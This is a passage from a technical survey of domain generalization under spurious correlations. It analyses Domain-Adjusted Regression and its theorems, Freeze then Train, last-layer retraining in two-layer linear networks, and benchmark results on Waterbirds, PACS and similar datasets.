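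The control does not show what ERM would learn from random weights, because every network in the experiment started from pretrained weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, even though the test domain is supposed to be unseen. Some of the features that carried over may come from the pretraining images, and fine-tuning may have made them easier to use.

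In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), a classifier retrained on ERM features did better on Waterbirds than one retrained on features from reweighting or group DRO.

### Domain-adjusted regression

A network's features may carry the same information in a different form for photographs than for sketches, for instance with some features on a larger scale. Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) tries to undo such differences before it fits a classifier. It takes the frozen ERM features $x$ and proceeds as follows.

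1. For each training domain $e$, compute the mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$ of the features, and multiply the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$. This is called whitening. Afterwards the features have variance 1 in every direction and are uncorrelated.
2. Restrict the weights $\beta$ so that a domain's mean has no effect on the prediction. With two classes, this means $\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e=0$ for every training domain.
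3. Subject to that constraint, fit one weight vector to all the domains together by minimizing $\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(y\,\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x)\big]$. This is a convex problem, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
4. For the new domain, guess a covariance $\bar\Sigma$ and predict with $\beta^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}x$. The researchers average the matrices $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ of the training domains and use the result as $\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}$.

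The second step constrains the weights to ignore the mean. This is needed because complete whitening would also subtract the mean, which is unknown for an unseen domain. If the weights ignore the mean, subtracting it makes no difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried estimating the new mean, but accuracy was much worse because the means vary a lot between domains. Their code replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. Accuracy hardly depended on the penalty's strength once it was at least 1, but it fell when they removed the penalty and, in almost all cases, when they removed the whitening.

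This procedure is based on a model in which the frozen features are a linear transform of some true latent features:

$$x=A_e\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\varepsilon_0+b_e,\qquad y=\beta^{*\top}\varepsilon+\eta.$$

Here $b_e$ is the mean of the latents in domain $e$, $\varepsilon_0$ is their variation around it, and $\eta$ is independent noise. For classification, $\beta^{*\top}\varepsilon$ is the log-odds of the label instead. The matrix $A_e$ and the mean $b_e$ can change between domains, while $\beta^*$ stays the same.

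If the latents have identity covariance, as the theorems require, the covariance of $x$ is $A_eA_e^\top$. This does not determine $A_e$, because rotating the latents before applying $A_e$ gives the same covariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore assume that the right singular vectors of $A_e$, which describe this rotation, are the same in every domain. Whitening then recovers the latents, $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x=\varepsilon$.

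### An example with one unstable scale

Let there be two independent latents with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\eta,\qquad x=(\varepsilon_1,\;s\,\varepsilon_2).$$

The scale $s$ is 1 in the first training domain and 3 in the second, and both domains have the same number of examples. A predictor that gives the features weights 1 and $w$ has error $(1-ws)\varepsilon_2+\eta$, so its excess error, the part beyond the noise, is $(1-ws)^2$.

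Pooled regression, which is ERM on the two domains together, gives the second feature the weight

$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_2y]}{\mathbb{E}[x_2^2]}=\frac{(1+3)/2}{(1+9)/2}=0.4.$$

The weight 0.4 is a compromise between the ideal weights of 1 and 1/3, and its average excess error on the training domains is 0.2. In a new domain with $s=6$, its excess error is $(1-6\cdot 0.4)^2=1.96$.

Dropping the second feature raises the error by 1 in every domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does this when it achieves its goal, a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every domain. (IRMv1, the penalty used in practice to approximate this goal, does not always reach it.) The best weight on $x_2$ is $1/s$, which varies across domains, so the only way to meet the requirement is to discard $x_2$. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this too conservative when the new domain will resemble the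 old ones. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) makes a similar argument with information theory, proving that forcing features to be the same across domains raises the error on the training domains by at least an amount that depends on how much the domains differ in how informative they are about the label.

DARE divides the second feature by its standard deviation in each domain. Both training domains then have features $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2)$, and the regression gives the weights (1, 1) with no excess error. In the new domain, DARE must divide by a guess $g$ of the standard deviation $s$, and the excess error becomes $(1-s/g)^2$. This is zero when $g=s$. When $s=6$ and $g=3$ it is 1, the same as dropping the feature, and a smaller $g$ makes it larger.

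The researchers' averaging rule gives $1/g=(1+1/3)/2$, so $g=1.5$. The table compares this rule with the alternatives. The predictor in the last column uses the standard deviation of $x_2$ in unlabeled data from the new domain.

| Scale $s$ in the new domain | Pooled regression | Second feature dropped | DARE, averaged whitening | DARE, scale measured on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
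| 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| −3 | 4.84 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Pooled regression does better than averaged whitening in every row except the first. A weight of 0.4 is equivalent to guessing $g=2.5$, which happens to be a better guess here. Any guess made in advance makes DARE a fixed linear function of the frozen features, so it cannot adapt to the new domain and can only be a better or worse compromise than ERM.

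A fixed weight can limit the worst-case excess error if we know the range of scales to expect. For $s$ between 1 and 6, a weight of 2/7 keeps the excess error below 0.52, about half the excess error from dropping the feature. This advantage shrinks as the range widens, and if $s$ can be negative as well as positive, no fixed weight improves on dropping the feature in the worst case.

The last row also shows a limit of unlabeled data. Scales of −3 and 3 give the same variance, so the variance cannot reveal that the feature's relation to the label has reversed. The assumption about singular vectors does not rule out this case.

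### What the theorems guarantee

In the regression version, whitening turns every training domain into the same problem, and the excess training error of a weight vector is its squared distance from $\beta^*$. The constraint requires $\beta^\top b_e=0$ for every training domain. The solution is therefore the point closest to $\beta^*$ among those that satisfy the constraint,

$$\hat\beta=\hat\Pi\beta^*,$$

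where $\hat\Pi$ is the projection that removes every direction in which the training means lie. For classification with Gaussian latents, the solution is $\alpha\hat\Pi\beta^*$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The removed latents act as extra noise, which lowers the predictor's confidence without changing the direction of its weights.

DARE therefore discards features too. If the mean of $\varepsilon_2$ in the example were 0 in the first domain and 2 in the second, the constraint would force its weight to zero, and DARE would lose what IRM loses. DARE improves on IRM only for features whose scale or mixture varies while their latent mean stays at zero.

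The main theorem is about the worst domain that could follow. Write $\Delta=\Sigma_{new}^{1/2}\bar\Sigma^{-1/2}-I$ for the error of the covariance guess. In the example, its entry for the second feature is $s/g-1$. The theorem allows any new domain that meets three restrictions:

- The latent mean has length at most $\rho$.
- The error $\Delta$ moves only a limited amount of the prediction from the directions DARE keeps into the directions it removes. A constant $B$ sets the limit.
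- Within the directions DARE keeps, predicting with the true weights and the guessed covariance is still better than always predicting zero.

Rosenfeld and colleagues put no limit on further changes along directions in which the training means already varied. Under these restrictions, they state that the largest excess error of DARE is

$$(1+\rho^2)\big(\|\beta^*\|^2+2B\,\|\hat\Pi\beta^*\|\,\|(I-\hat\Pi)\beta^*\|\big),$$

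and that DARE is minimax, meaning that no other linear predictor has a smaller worst case.

A predictor that always outputs zero has excess error equal to the mean square of $\beta^{*\top}\varepsilon$, which is at most $(1+\rho^2)\|\beta^*\|^2$. When $B$ is positive and DARE has kept part of $\beta^*$ and removed part of it, this bound is smaller than DARE's worst-case excess error. The minimax claim then fails, since the zero predictor is one of the linear predictors it covers. When $B=0$, the two worst cases are equal.

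The appendix shows that the claim is weaker when $B=0$. If a predictor gives any weight to a direction in which the training means varied, some allowed domain makes its error arbitrarily large. The same is true if its weights point in any direction other than that of $\hat\Pi\beta^*$, because the third restriction limits only errors that affect the true weights. The remaining predictors are $\alpha\hat\Pi\beta^*$ with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and they all have the same worst-case error, including the zero predictor at $\alpha=0$. Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish DARE from the zero predictor by noting that DARE's error comes arbitrarily close to the worst case without reaching it. If the new domain's latent mean is zero, DARE is strictly better than predicting zero in every allowed domain, but the third restriction already assumes this.

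In the example, $\beta^*=(1,1)$ and the means are zero, so both worst cases are 2. DARE approaches this value when the scales of both features shrink toward zero in the new domain, because its output then approaches zero. If instead only $s$ can change and the first feature keeps its scale, the third restriction allows $s$ to be up to 2.41 times the guess. DARE's excess error can again approach 2, while dropping the second feature gives an excess error of 1. The theorem rules out dropping the feature only because its set of allowed domains also includes arbitrarily strong mixtures of the two features. It therefore does not show that DARE beats IRM when the scale of a feature changes, the case that motivated it.

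A separate theorem assumes that some directions never vary and that the latent means $b_e$ are random Gaussian vectors covering the remaining $r$ directions. Each new training domain then typically reveals one more direction to remove, so with at least $r$ domains, DARE recovers the weights that use only the stable directions. Most invariant methods need one more domain.

For fewer than $r$ domains, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error that falls as $1/\sqrt{E}$ in the number of domains $E$, and they present it as the first guarantee of gradual improvement. The bound contains a factor $\|\Sigma_b\|/\xi$, where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the means and $\xi$ is the smallest gap between its consecutive eigenvalues. This factor is at least $r$, because there are $r$ such gaps between the largest eigenvalue and zero. Since $E$ is smaller than $r$, the whole bound is always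 larger than a constant times $\sqrt r$, so it doesn't show whether a few domains are enough.

### Is the premise right?

The theorems assume the features are already a linear transform of the true latents, but the paper doesn't prove that ERM produces such features. The support for this assumption is the frozen-feature experiment, which instead shows that a single linear classifier, without whitening, can do well on all the domains if it is trained on labels from each of them.

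A high score on the new domain after training with its labels does not tell us whether the domains differ by a linear transform, or whether whitening would undo it. In the example, adding the domain with $s=6$ to the pooled regression gives the second feature a weight of 0.22 and reduces the excess error in that domain from 1.96 to 0.09, but the resulting cheating classifier has an excess error of 0.61 in the domain with $s=1$.

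In a more direct test, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers fitted a separate linear classifier for each domain and measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers, which is 1 for identical directions. Under the model, whitening should make them nearly identical. On VLCS, a set of four photo collections, the average similarity rose from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72 with whitening, depending on the test domain. On PACS, which contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, it rose from about 0.8 to 0.9. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office objects, it rose only from about 0.63 to 0.69. Even after whitening, the weights for VLCS and Office-Home differ noticeably between domains, perhaps partly because each classifier was fitted to limited data.

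They also checked the covariance guess. The average training whitener differed from the test domain's whitener by a normalized squared error of less than 0.1 in every case except the sketches of PACS, where it was 0.22. But many domains had fewer images than features, so the researchers added a multiple of the identity to each covariance. This gives the whitener the same value for every domain in directions where the domain has no variation. Those directions weigh heavily in the comparison, so the small errors are weaker evidence for the guess than they seem.

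DARE's model does not fit the spurious correlations in the two-sign example. It sets the log-odds of the label to $\beta^{*\top}\varepsilon$, so if the latent means are zero, the mean square of these log-odds is $\|\beta^*\|^2$ in every domain. In the two training sets of Kamath and colleagues' example, where color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, the mean squares are 4.0 and 8.0, and no choice of $A_e$ can account for the difference. DARE is designed for domains that represent the same information differently, but a change in the agreement rate $p$ changes the information itself.

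In the model of *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features* (Zhong, Pan and Lei, 2024), all domains share one representation, but each has its own weights from the features to the label. Some of these weights vary little between domains and others vary a lot. Since the weights don't affect the distribution of the inputs, unlabeled data cannot reveal them. The paper's method learns the more stable features from the training domains and then fine-tunes on a small labeled sample from the new domain.

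The premise can also fail when features are nonlinear. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to copy the representations of pretrained models that generalize well, such as CLIP, and then fitted linear classifiers on both using only the training distribution. The copies matched the originals on that distribution. Under distribution shift, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals on datasets derived from ImageNet, and less of it on DomainNet. Features that agree on the training distribution can evidently differ elsewhere.

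Zhang and colleagues explain this with a two-layer ReLU network and background features uncorrelated with the label. A hidden neuron tends to be active mostly for one class. The background appears in both classes, but the neuron's gradient averages mainly over the examples that activate it, so the background's contributions do not cancel and the neuron acquires a background component. When the background changes, the neuron's input changes too, and the ReLU may switch the neuron off. A linear network does not behave this way, and whitening cannot in general undo the effect. The result is consistent with the frozen-feature experiment because the classifier in that experiment had labels from the new domain.

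Training length may also matter. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) found that, on a version of Colored MNIST, ERM learned both the invariant and the spurious features, relied more on the spurious ones, and forgot some features with further training.

### Benchmark results

In a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted several linear methods on the same frozen ERM features, without access to the test domain. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of test domain. Reweighted ERM is ERM with the domains rescaled so that large ones do not dominate.

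| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

DARE gained about 3 points over ERM on Office-Home, 2 on DomainNet and 1 on PACS, and lost slightly on VLCS, where one test domain was 3.6 points worse. Using labels from the test domain had gained 10 to 15 points, so most of the available improvement still required those labels.

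IRM beat ERM on three of the four datasets here, which it had not done in end-to-end training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists end-to-end DomainNet averages of 40.9 for ERM and 33.9 for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that IRM either learns worse features than ERM or is harder to optimize over a deep network. But its gain on frozen features was probably not due to invariance, because reweighted ERM did nearly as well and IRM's accuracy tended to fall as its penalty increased.

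DARE can also use unlabeled examples from the new domain at test time, which would remove the need to guess the covariance. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian latents, the excess error then goes to zero as the number of examples grows, provided there are at least on the order of $d^2$ examples for $d$ features. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, $d^2$ is more than four million. In their experiments, DARE with unlabeled data did not outperform existing methods for this setting, and they suspect this was because they had too few examples.

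Stronger ERM baselines have since appeared. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tuned training length, use of validation data, initialization and regularization. It improved on earlier ERM baselines by more than 5% on average over five datasets with a ResNet-50, which is more than DARE had gained on any of its four. The ERM baseline of Zhong and colleagues reached 70.4% on Office-Home, 85.2% on PACS and 78.6% on VLCS, each slightly above DARE's 2022 figure. Their protocol was different, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but the differences between baselines are as large as the improvement claimed for DARE.

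## How much of the core feature does a two-layer linear network keep?

DARE and the linear models before it take the features as given. Ye and colleagues analyzed the training of the features too, to find out when a new last layer can rescue an ERM network. They used the regression data behind the core share and a network with two layers and no ReLU:

$$f(x)=xWb.$$

The input $x$ is a row of $d$ numbers, the core features $x_c$ followed by the spurious features $x_s$. The matrix $W$ turns $x$ into $m$ hidden features, and the last layer $b$ combines those into a prediction. The network can compute only what linear regression can, but we can keep its representation, $xW$, while replacing $b$.

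Suppose there are several core features $x_c$ and several spurious features $x_s$. The label is $y=x_c\beta+\varepsilon_{core}$, and the spurious features are $x_s=y\gamma^\top+\varepsilon_{spu}$ in training but only $\varepsilon_{spu}$ at test, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are unit vectors. The core signal lies in $k$ directions, and the core features vary more in each of these directions than either noise term does. The hidden layer is much narrower than the input but much wider than $k$, so it can represent the signal.

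Training minimizes squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on unlimited data. The weights then change according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=r\,b^\top,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=W^\top r,\qquad r=\mathbb{E}[x^\top y]-\mathbb{E}[x^\top x]\,Wb.$$

The error falls fastest when the overall weights $Wb$ move in the direction $r$. At any moment, every hidden unit's weights move along $r$, at a speed proportional to the unit's last-layer weight. Learning from the labels therefore moves all the units toward one mixture of core and spurious features, and the units differ only because their starting weights differed. In the test stage, $W$ stays fixed and a new $b$ minimizes the squared error on unlimited test data.

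### Refitting a single hidden unit

With one hidden unit and scalar features, we can calculate the outcome exactly. Training ends with the best predictor for the training data, so the hidden feature is, up to a scale that the last layer absorbs,

$$h=\alpha x_c+(1-\alpha)x_s,$$

where $\alpha=\eta_{spu}^2/(\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2)$ is the core share. At test, $h=\alpha x_c+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon_{spu}$. The new last layer is a single number $b$, and with $g=\mathbb{E}[x_c^2]$ the error is

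$$\eta_{core}^2+g(1-b\alpha)^2+b^2(1-\alpha)^2\eta_{spu}^2.$$

The middle term is the core signal that the predictor fails to reproduce, and the last is noise that comes along with it. Setting $b=1/\alpha$ restores the core signal in full, but it multiplies the spurious noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\eta_{core}^2/\eta_{spu}^2$, which adds noise of variance $\nu=\eta_{core}^4/\eta_{spu}^2$. The best $b$ is a compromise, $g\alpha/(g\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\eta_{spu}^2)$. Substituting it and dividing by the lowest possible error, $\eta_{core}^2$, gives

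$$\frac{\text{retrained error}}{\text{optimal error}}=1+\frac{1}{\eta_{core}^2}\cdot\frac{g\,\nu}{g+\nu}\;\longrightarrow\;1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}\quad\text{as } g\to\infty.$$

For a signal variance of $g=10$, the errors are as follows.

| Core noise variance | Spurious noise variance | Core share | Test error before refitting | After refitting | Lowest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
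| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.91 | 1 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 11.04 | 10.15 | 4 | 2.54 |

In the last row, refitting hardly helps. Fully restoring the core signal would require $b=5$ and give an error of 20, compared with 14 for always predicting zero. The best choice, $b=1.92$, raises the core weight only from 0.2 to 0.38. The hidden unit contains the core feature, but changing the last layer cannot change the ratio of that feature to the noise in the unit.

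Refitting reduces the error much more when the signal is strong. With $g=100$ and both noise variances equal to 1, the error falls from 26.25 to 1.99, because most of the original error came from shrinking a large signal by half. The refitted error is still about twice the optimum.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers networks with many hidden units when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, $0<\eta_{core}<\eta_{spu}$. It assumes that the overall weights $Wb$ never come closer to zero than some constant during training. At every time $t$, the test error after refitting is then at most

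$$\Big(1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}\Big)\,\eta_{core}^2+O(1/t).$$

The proof refits the last layer only by rescaling it. Let $c$ be the weight that the trained network gives to the copy of the label inside $x_s$. The network's training residual is the core output plus the spurious noise minus $(1-c)y$. Dividing $b$ by $1-c$ makes the test residual equal to the training residual divided by $1-c$, so the test error is the training error divided by $(1-c)^2$. At the end of training, $1-c=\alpha$ and the training error is $\alpha\eta_{core}^2$, which gives the bound.

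The problem is not convex in $W$ and $b$ together, so it remains to show that training reaches the minimum. Ye and colleagues do this using the fact that the matrix $W^\top W-bb^\top$ stays constant during gradient flow, which keeps $b$ from shrinking to zero as long as $Wb$ is bounded away from zero. The explicit solution in their appendix treats matrices as if they commuted, which they generally do not. Their conclusion still holds, because differentiating the excess training error directly shows that it decays at least exponentially, which is faster than $1/t$.

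Rescaling by $1/(1-c)$ works at the end of training for any noise levels, because $\alpha$ is always positive. The long-run bound therefore also holds when the core noise is larger, but it is weak in that case because the factor exceeds 2 and grows without limit.

Theorem 2 shows that the retrained error can indeed be large when $\eta_{core}>\eta_{spu}$. Let $W_c$ and $W_s$ be the rows of $W$ that belong to the core and spurious features, and suppose that after training the columns of $W_c$ are linearly independent. The ratio of retrained to optimal error is then at least

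$$1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{2\eta_{spu}^2}\,\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\,\sigma_{\min}(W_c)^2}{2\eta_{spu}^2}\Big).$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the core features' covariance and $\sigma_{\min}(W_c)$ is the smallest singular value of $W_c$. Their product measures the minimum core variation in any combination of hidden units.

The proof starts from an exact formula for the ratio,

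$$1+\frac{\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{spu}^2}\;\gamma^\top\Big(I+\eta_{spu}^2\,W_s\big(W_c^\top\Sigma W_c\big)^{-1}W_s^\top\Big)^{-1}\gamma,$$

which for one hidden unit reduces to the calculation above. The conserved matrix and the size of the starting weights then limit how large $W_s$ can become, which keeps the last factor away from zero. The guarantee can be loose. In the third row of the table, if the two layers start with weights of equal size, it promises a ratio of about 1.5, and the true ratio is 2.54.

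The formula also shows how a new last layer could remove the spurious feature. If some combination of hidden units responds to the spurious feature and hardly at all to the core feature, the new layer can use it to subtract the spurious part from the other units. The assumption about $W_c$ rules out combinations that don't respond to the core feature at all. Ye and colleagues write that this assumption almost surely holds when $m<d$, but it fails whenever there are more hidden units than core inputs, because $W_c$ has only one row per core input.

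### Adding noise to real images

To test the role of noise, the researchers built Dominoes images from photographs of cars and trucks (core) and handwritten zeros and ones (spurious). They gave the wrong label to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the photographs, independently did the same for the digits, and then joined photographs and digits whose labels matched. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with ERM, refitted its last layer on images with random digits, and scored it against the correct labels.

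For comparison, they also refitted the last layer of the pretrained network without any training on Dominoes. The difference between the two accuracies measures how much ERM improved or damaged the features. When the core noise was lower than the spurious noise, ERM improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. The gain shrank as the core noise rose or the spurious noise fell, and at worst ERM lowered accuracy by 12 points because it damaged features the pretrained network already had.

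The gain also shrank when the digits became more reliable but the photographs' noise stayed the same, as the model predicts. Memorizing wrong labels may distort a network's features even without a spurious correlation, but label noise alone would not cause this drop.

The researchers had less control over Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair color and the spurious feature is gender. They flipped up to 10% of the labels while keeping the spurious noise at 5% in Waterbirds and 6% in CelebA. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after refitting a ResNet-50. The last row for each dataset is Freeze then Train, Ye and colleagues' remedy.

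| Dataset | Features | No wrong labels | 6% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 95.0 | 90.8 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds | Pretraining only | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Waterbirds | Freeze then Train | 94.5 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.0 | 94.3 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | Pretraining only | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| CelebA | Freeze then Train | 95.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 |

On Waterbirds, ERM fell behind pretraining at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise of 5%. The theorems don't predict this crossover, even though it is close to their threshold. They compare the retrained network with the best possible predictor, and in the one-unit formula the error rises smoothly through the point where the two noises are equal. Where ERM falls behind pretraining depends on how good the pretrained features are. On CelebA, ERM was still slightly better than pretraining at 10% core noise, well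 past equality.

These accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones for Waterbirds, because Ye and colleagues grouped the test images by background alone. They considered it meaningless to split by label as well when labels may be wrong. With only two groups, a classifier that always answers "landbird" gets 77.8% in both. The researchers report exactly this figure for both the worst-group and average accuracy of a method called CVaR-DRO at core noise of 6% or more, so its retrained classifier had probably stopped telling the birds apart. CVaR-DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and the researchers suggest that many of these are mislabeled under label noise.

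### Freezing some features before training

The remedy is to keep some features that the labels have not shaped. Freeze then Train (FTT) has four steps.

1. Start from a pretrained network and compute its features for the training images.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these features vary most and needs no labels. Keep enough directions to fill a chosen fraction of the final representation, 25% by default, and freeze them.
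3. Make a second copy of the pretrained network to supply the remaining features. Train this copy, together with a last layer on top of both parts, with ERM.
4. At test, refit the last layer on both parts.

Theorem 3 says that in the linear model the refitted error converges to the optimum for almost any noise levels, provided that there are more than $k$ frozen features. The reason is easiest to see with one core and one spurious feature. In the example with core noise 4 and spurious noise 1, ERM learns a multiple of $x_c+4x_s$. PCA on the training inputs finds a multiple of $x_c+1.28x_s$, since it follows the variance of the inputs and ignores their relation to the label. Two different mixtures are enough to cancel the spurious feature:

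$$1.47\,(x_c+1.28x_s)-0.47\,(x_c+4x_s)=x_c.$$

The retrained error falls from 10.15 to the optimal 4. Any second mixture would have given the same result, even a hidden unit with random weights. PCA matters when there are many inputs, because it can cover the signal with a few units, while random weights would require about as many units as there are inputs.

The table compares accuracies in percent after refitting the last layer. For Dominoes, Waterbirds and CelebA, they are worst-group accuracies averaged over the noise levels. For PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, which have no added noise, they are accuracies averaged over the test domains.

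| Dataset | ERM | Best other method tested | FTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 74.0 | none | 78.1 |
| Waterbirds | 91.4 | 91.7 (IRM) | 93.1 |
| CelebA | 94.2 | 94.2 (IRM) | 94.5 |
| PACS | 91.7 | 93.0 (group DRO) | 94.1 |
| Office-Home | 76.6 | 78.6 (group DRO) | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 83.5 (group DRO) | 85.6 |

FTT's largest gain over ERM was 9 points on Dominoes and 4.8 points on Waterbirds, the latter at 10% core noise. For the last three datasets, the researchers refitted the last layer with labels from the test domain, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' frozen-feature experiment, so the results don't measure performance without such labels.

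Waterbirds gives only weak evidence that the combination helps. Pretrained features with no further training averaged 92.9%, only 0.2 points below FTT, and were slightly better than FTT at 10% noise. This is unsurprising, since the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. FTT did better when half or three quarters of its features were frozen, averaging 93.6%. CelebA gives clearer support, because FTT beat pretrained features there by 2.3 points on average, although it beat ERM by only 0.3.

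The freeze step also needs a source of good features. Ye and colleagues note that PCA on a randomly initialized network would not work. They suggest methods such as contrastive learning, but concede that FTT may be no better than ERM if those methods also miss the core feature. This could well happen. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) reports that, on artificial graphs, features learned without labels did much worse than ERM features after a small classifier was refitted on balanced data. The label-free features contained mostly spurious information. Training without labels removes the preference for features with low noise but not the preference for features that vary a lot, and spurious features can easily vary a lot.

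### Does a wider hidden layer solve the problem?

In the model, the network keeps all of the core feature if the hidden layer is wide enough ($m>d$) and the starting weights are random. The matrix $W^\top W-bb^\top$ then has rank $d+1$ at the start, and training conserves it, so it has the same rank at the end. Adding $bb^\top$ back lowers the rank by at most one, so $W$ still has rank $d$ after training. The hidden layer therefore keeps all the information about the input, and a new last layer can reach the optimal error whatever the noise.

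Theorem 2 weakens gradually between the narrow and the wide case. With random starting weights, the smallest singular value of $W_c$ approaches zero as the number of hidden units approaches the number of core inputs.

This escape depends on the initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) uses the same conservation law to study two-layer linear networks whose layers start with different scales. If the two layers start exactly balanced, then $W^\top W=bb^\top$ throughout training. In a network with one output, $W$ then has rank one, so every hidden unit carries the same mixture. A balanced network with a million hidden units is therefore as hard to repair as a network with one. The paper associates balanced layers with the "rich" regime, in which training reshapes the representation, while large initial weights can lead to a "lazy" regime, in which the representation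 barely changes. The core feature stays decodable in the lazy network because training leaves the random mixtures nearly intact.

Most starting points lie somewhere in between. The conserved matrix implies that any combination of hidden units at right angles to $b$ ends up no larger than it was at the start. The directions needed to separate core from spurious features may therefore still exist but be tiny, so a last layer would need very large weights to use them. This does no harm with unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, but in practice the refit usually includes such a penalty.

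In the earlier example with core noise 4 and spurious noise 1, we add a small unit, $\delta(0.8x_c-0.2x_s)$, alongside the trained unit $0.2x_c+0.8x_s$. Refitting with a ridge penalty of 0.01 on the squared weights gives these test errors.

| Size $\delta$ of the added unit | Test error after refitting |
|---|---|
| No added unit | 10.15 |
| 0.01 | 9.64 |
| 0.1 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 |

Removing the spurious feature completely requires a weight of $1.18/\delta$ on the added unit, and at $\delta=0.01$ the penalty on a weight that large outweighs the benefit. Holstege and colleagues prove the general result for logistic regression, that an ordinary squared penalty on the weights acts on each direction of the representation in inverse proportion to its variance. Whitening the features first makes the penalty equal in all directions and, in the example, would make the small unit usable again. When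 there are few examples per feature, whitening can also magnify directions that contain only sampling noise.

Width does not necessarily help ReLU networks either. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied infinitely wide ReLU networks on data where one input separates the classes linearly and the others can separate them only nonlinearly. They proved that, with a rich initialization and if gradient flow converges, every neuron ends up depending only on that one input. If that input is the spurious feature, no last layer can recover the core feature. *Get rich quick* (2024) cites a similar earlier observation that small starting weights led the hidden neurons to align with a few directions set by the data, whatever the width.

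The evidence from deep networks is mixed. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reviews one study in which widening a ResNet-18 lowered its worst-group accuracy and another in which greater size did not harm pretrained networks. After FTT, Ye and colleagues compressed the features to 64 dimensions with PCA and refitted the last layer on those. Worst-group accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 94.2% on CelebA, almost the same as with all the features. Most of the useful information therefore fit in 64 dimensions, so a model with few hidden units may be more realistic than the width of a ResNet suggests.

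### Squared loss and linear units

Refitting the last layer on one hidden unit only rescales that unit's output, which reduces squared error but doesn't change any predicted class unless the sign or threshold also changes. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points with a new last layer, so their network must have had units with different mixtures of the core and spurious features, which the new layer could reweight. The one-unit calculation explains why refitting can fall short, but not why it often improves accuracy.

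Theorem 1 also does not explain the Waterbirds result, though Ye and colleagues intend it to. Without core noise, the core share is 1, so a fully trained network would not need a new last layer. In the model, refitting the last layer helps when the noise level is intermediate and the signal is strong.

Linear units also limit what we can conclude about mixing from this analysis. A linear unit responds to every example in the same way, so all units receive the same update direction $r$. ReLU neurons are active on different examples, so they can receive different updates. In a ReLU network that LaBonte and Muthukumar trained with a constant spurious correlation, the core and spurious features ended up in separate groups of neurons. A new last layer could then reduce the weight on one group without amplifying noise in the other.

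## Does a network learn both features when both are simple patterns?

Two analyses from 2023 use small convolutional networks instead of Ye and colleagues' network. Both represent the core feature and the spurious feature as a single fixed direction each, so the features can differ in strength and reliability but not in complexity. One analysis concludes that ERM learns both features, while the other concludes that it learns the spurious feature and almost nothing of the core one.

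### A network in which both features grow

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yongqiang Chen, Wei Huang and colleagues use inputs made of two patches, like two regions of an image. The first patch holds both features and the second holds only noise:

$$x_1=x_c\,v_c+x_s\,v_s,\qquad x_2=\xi.$$

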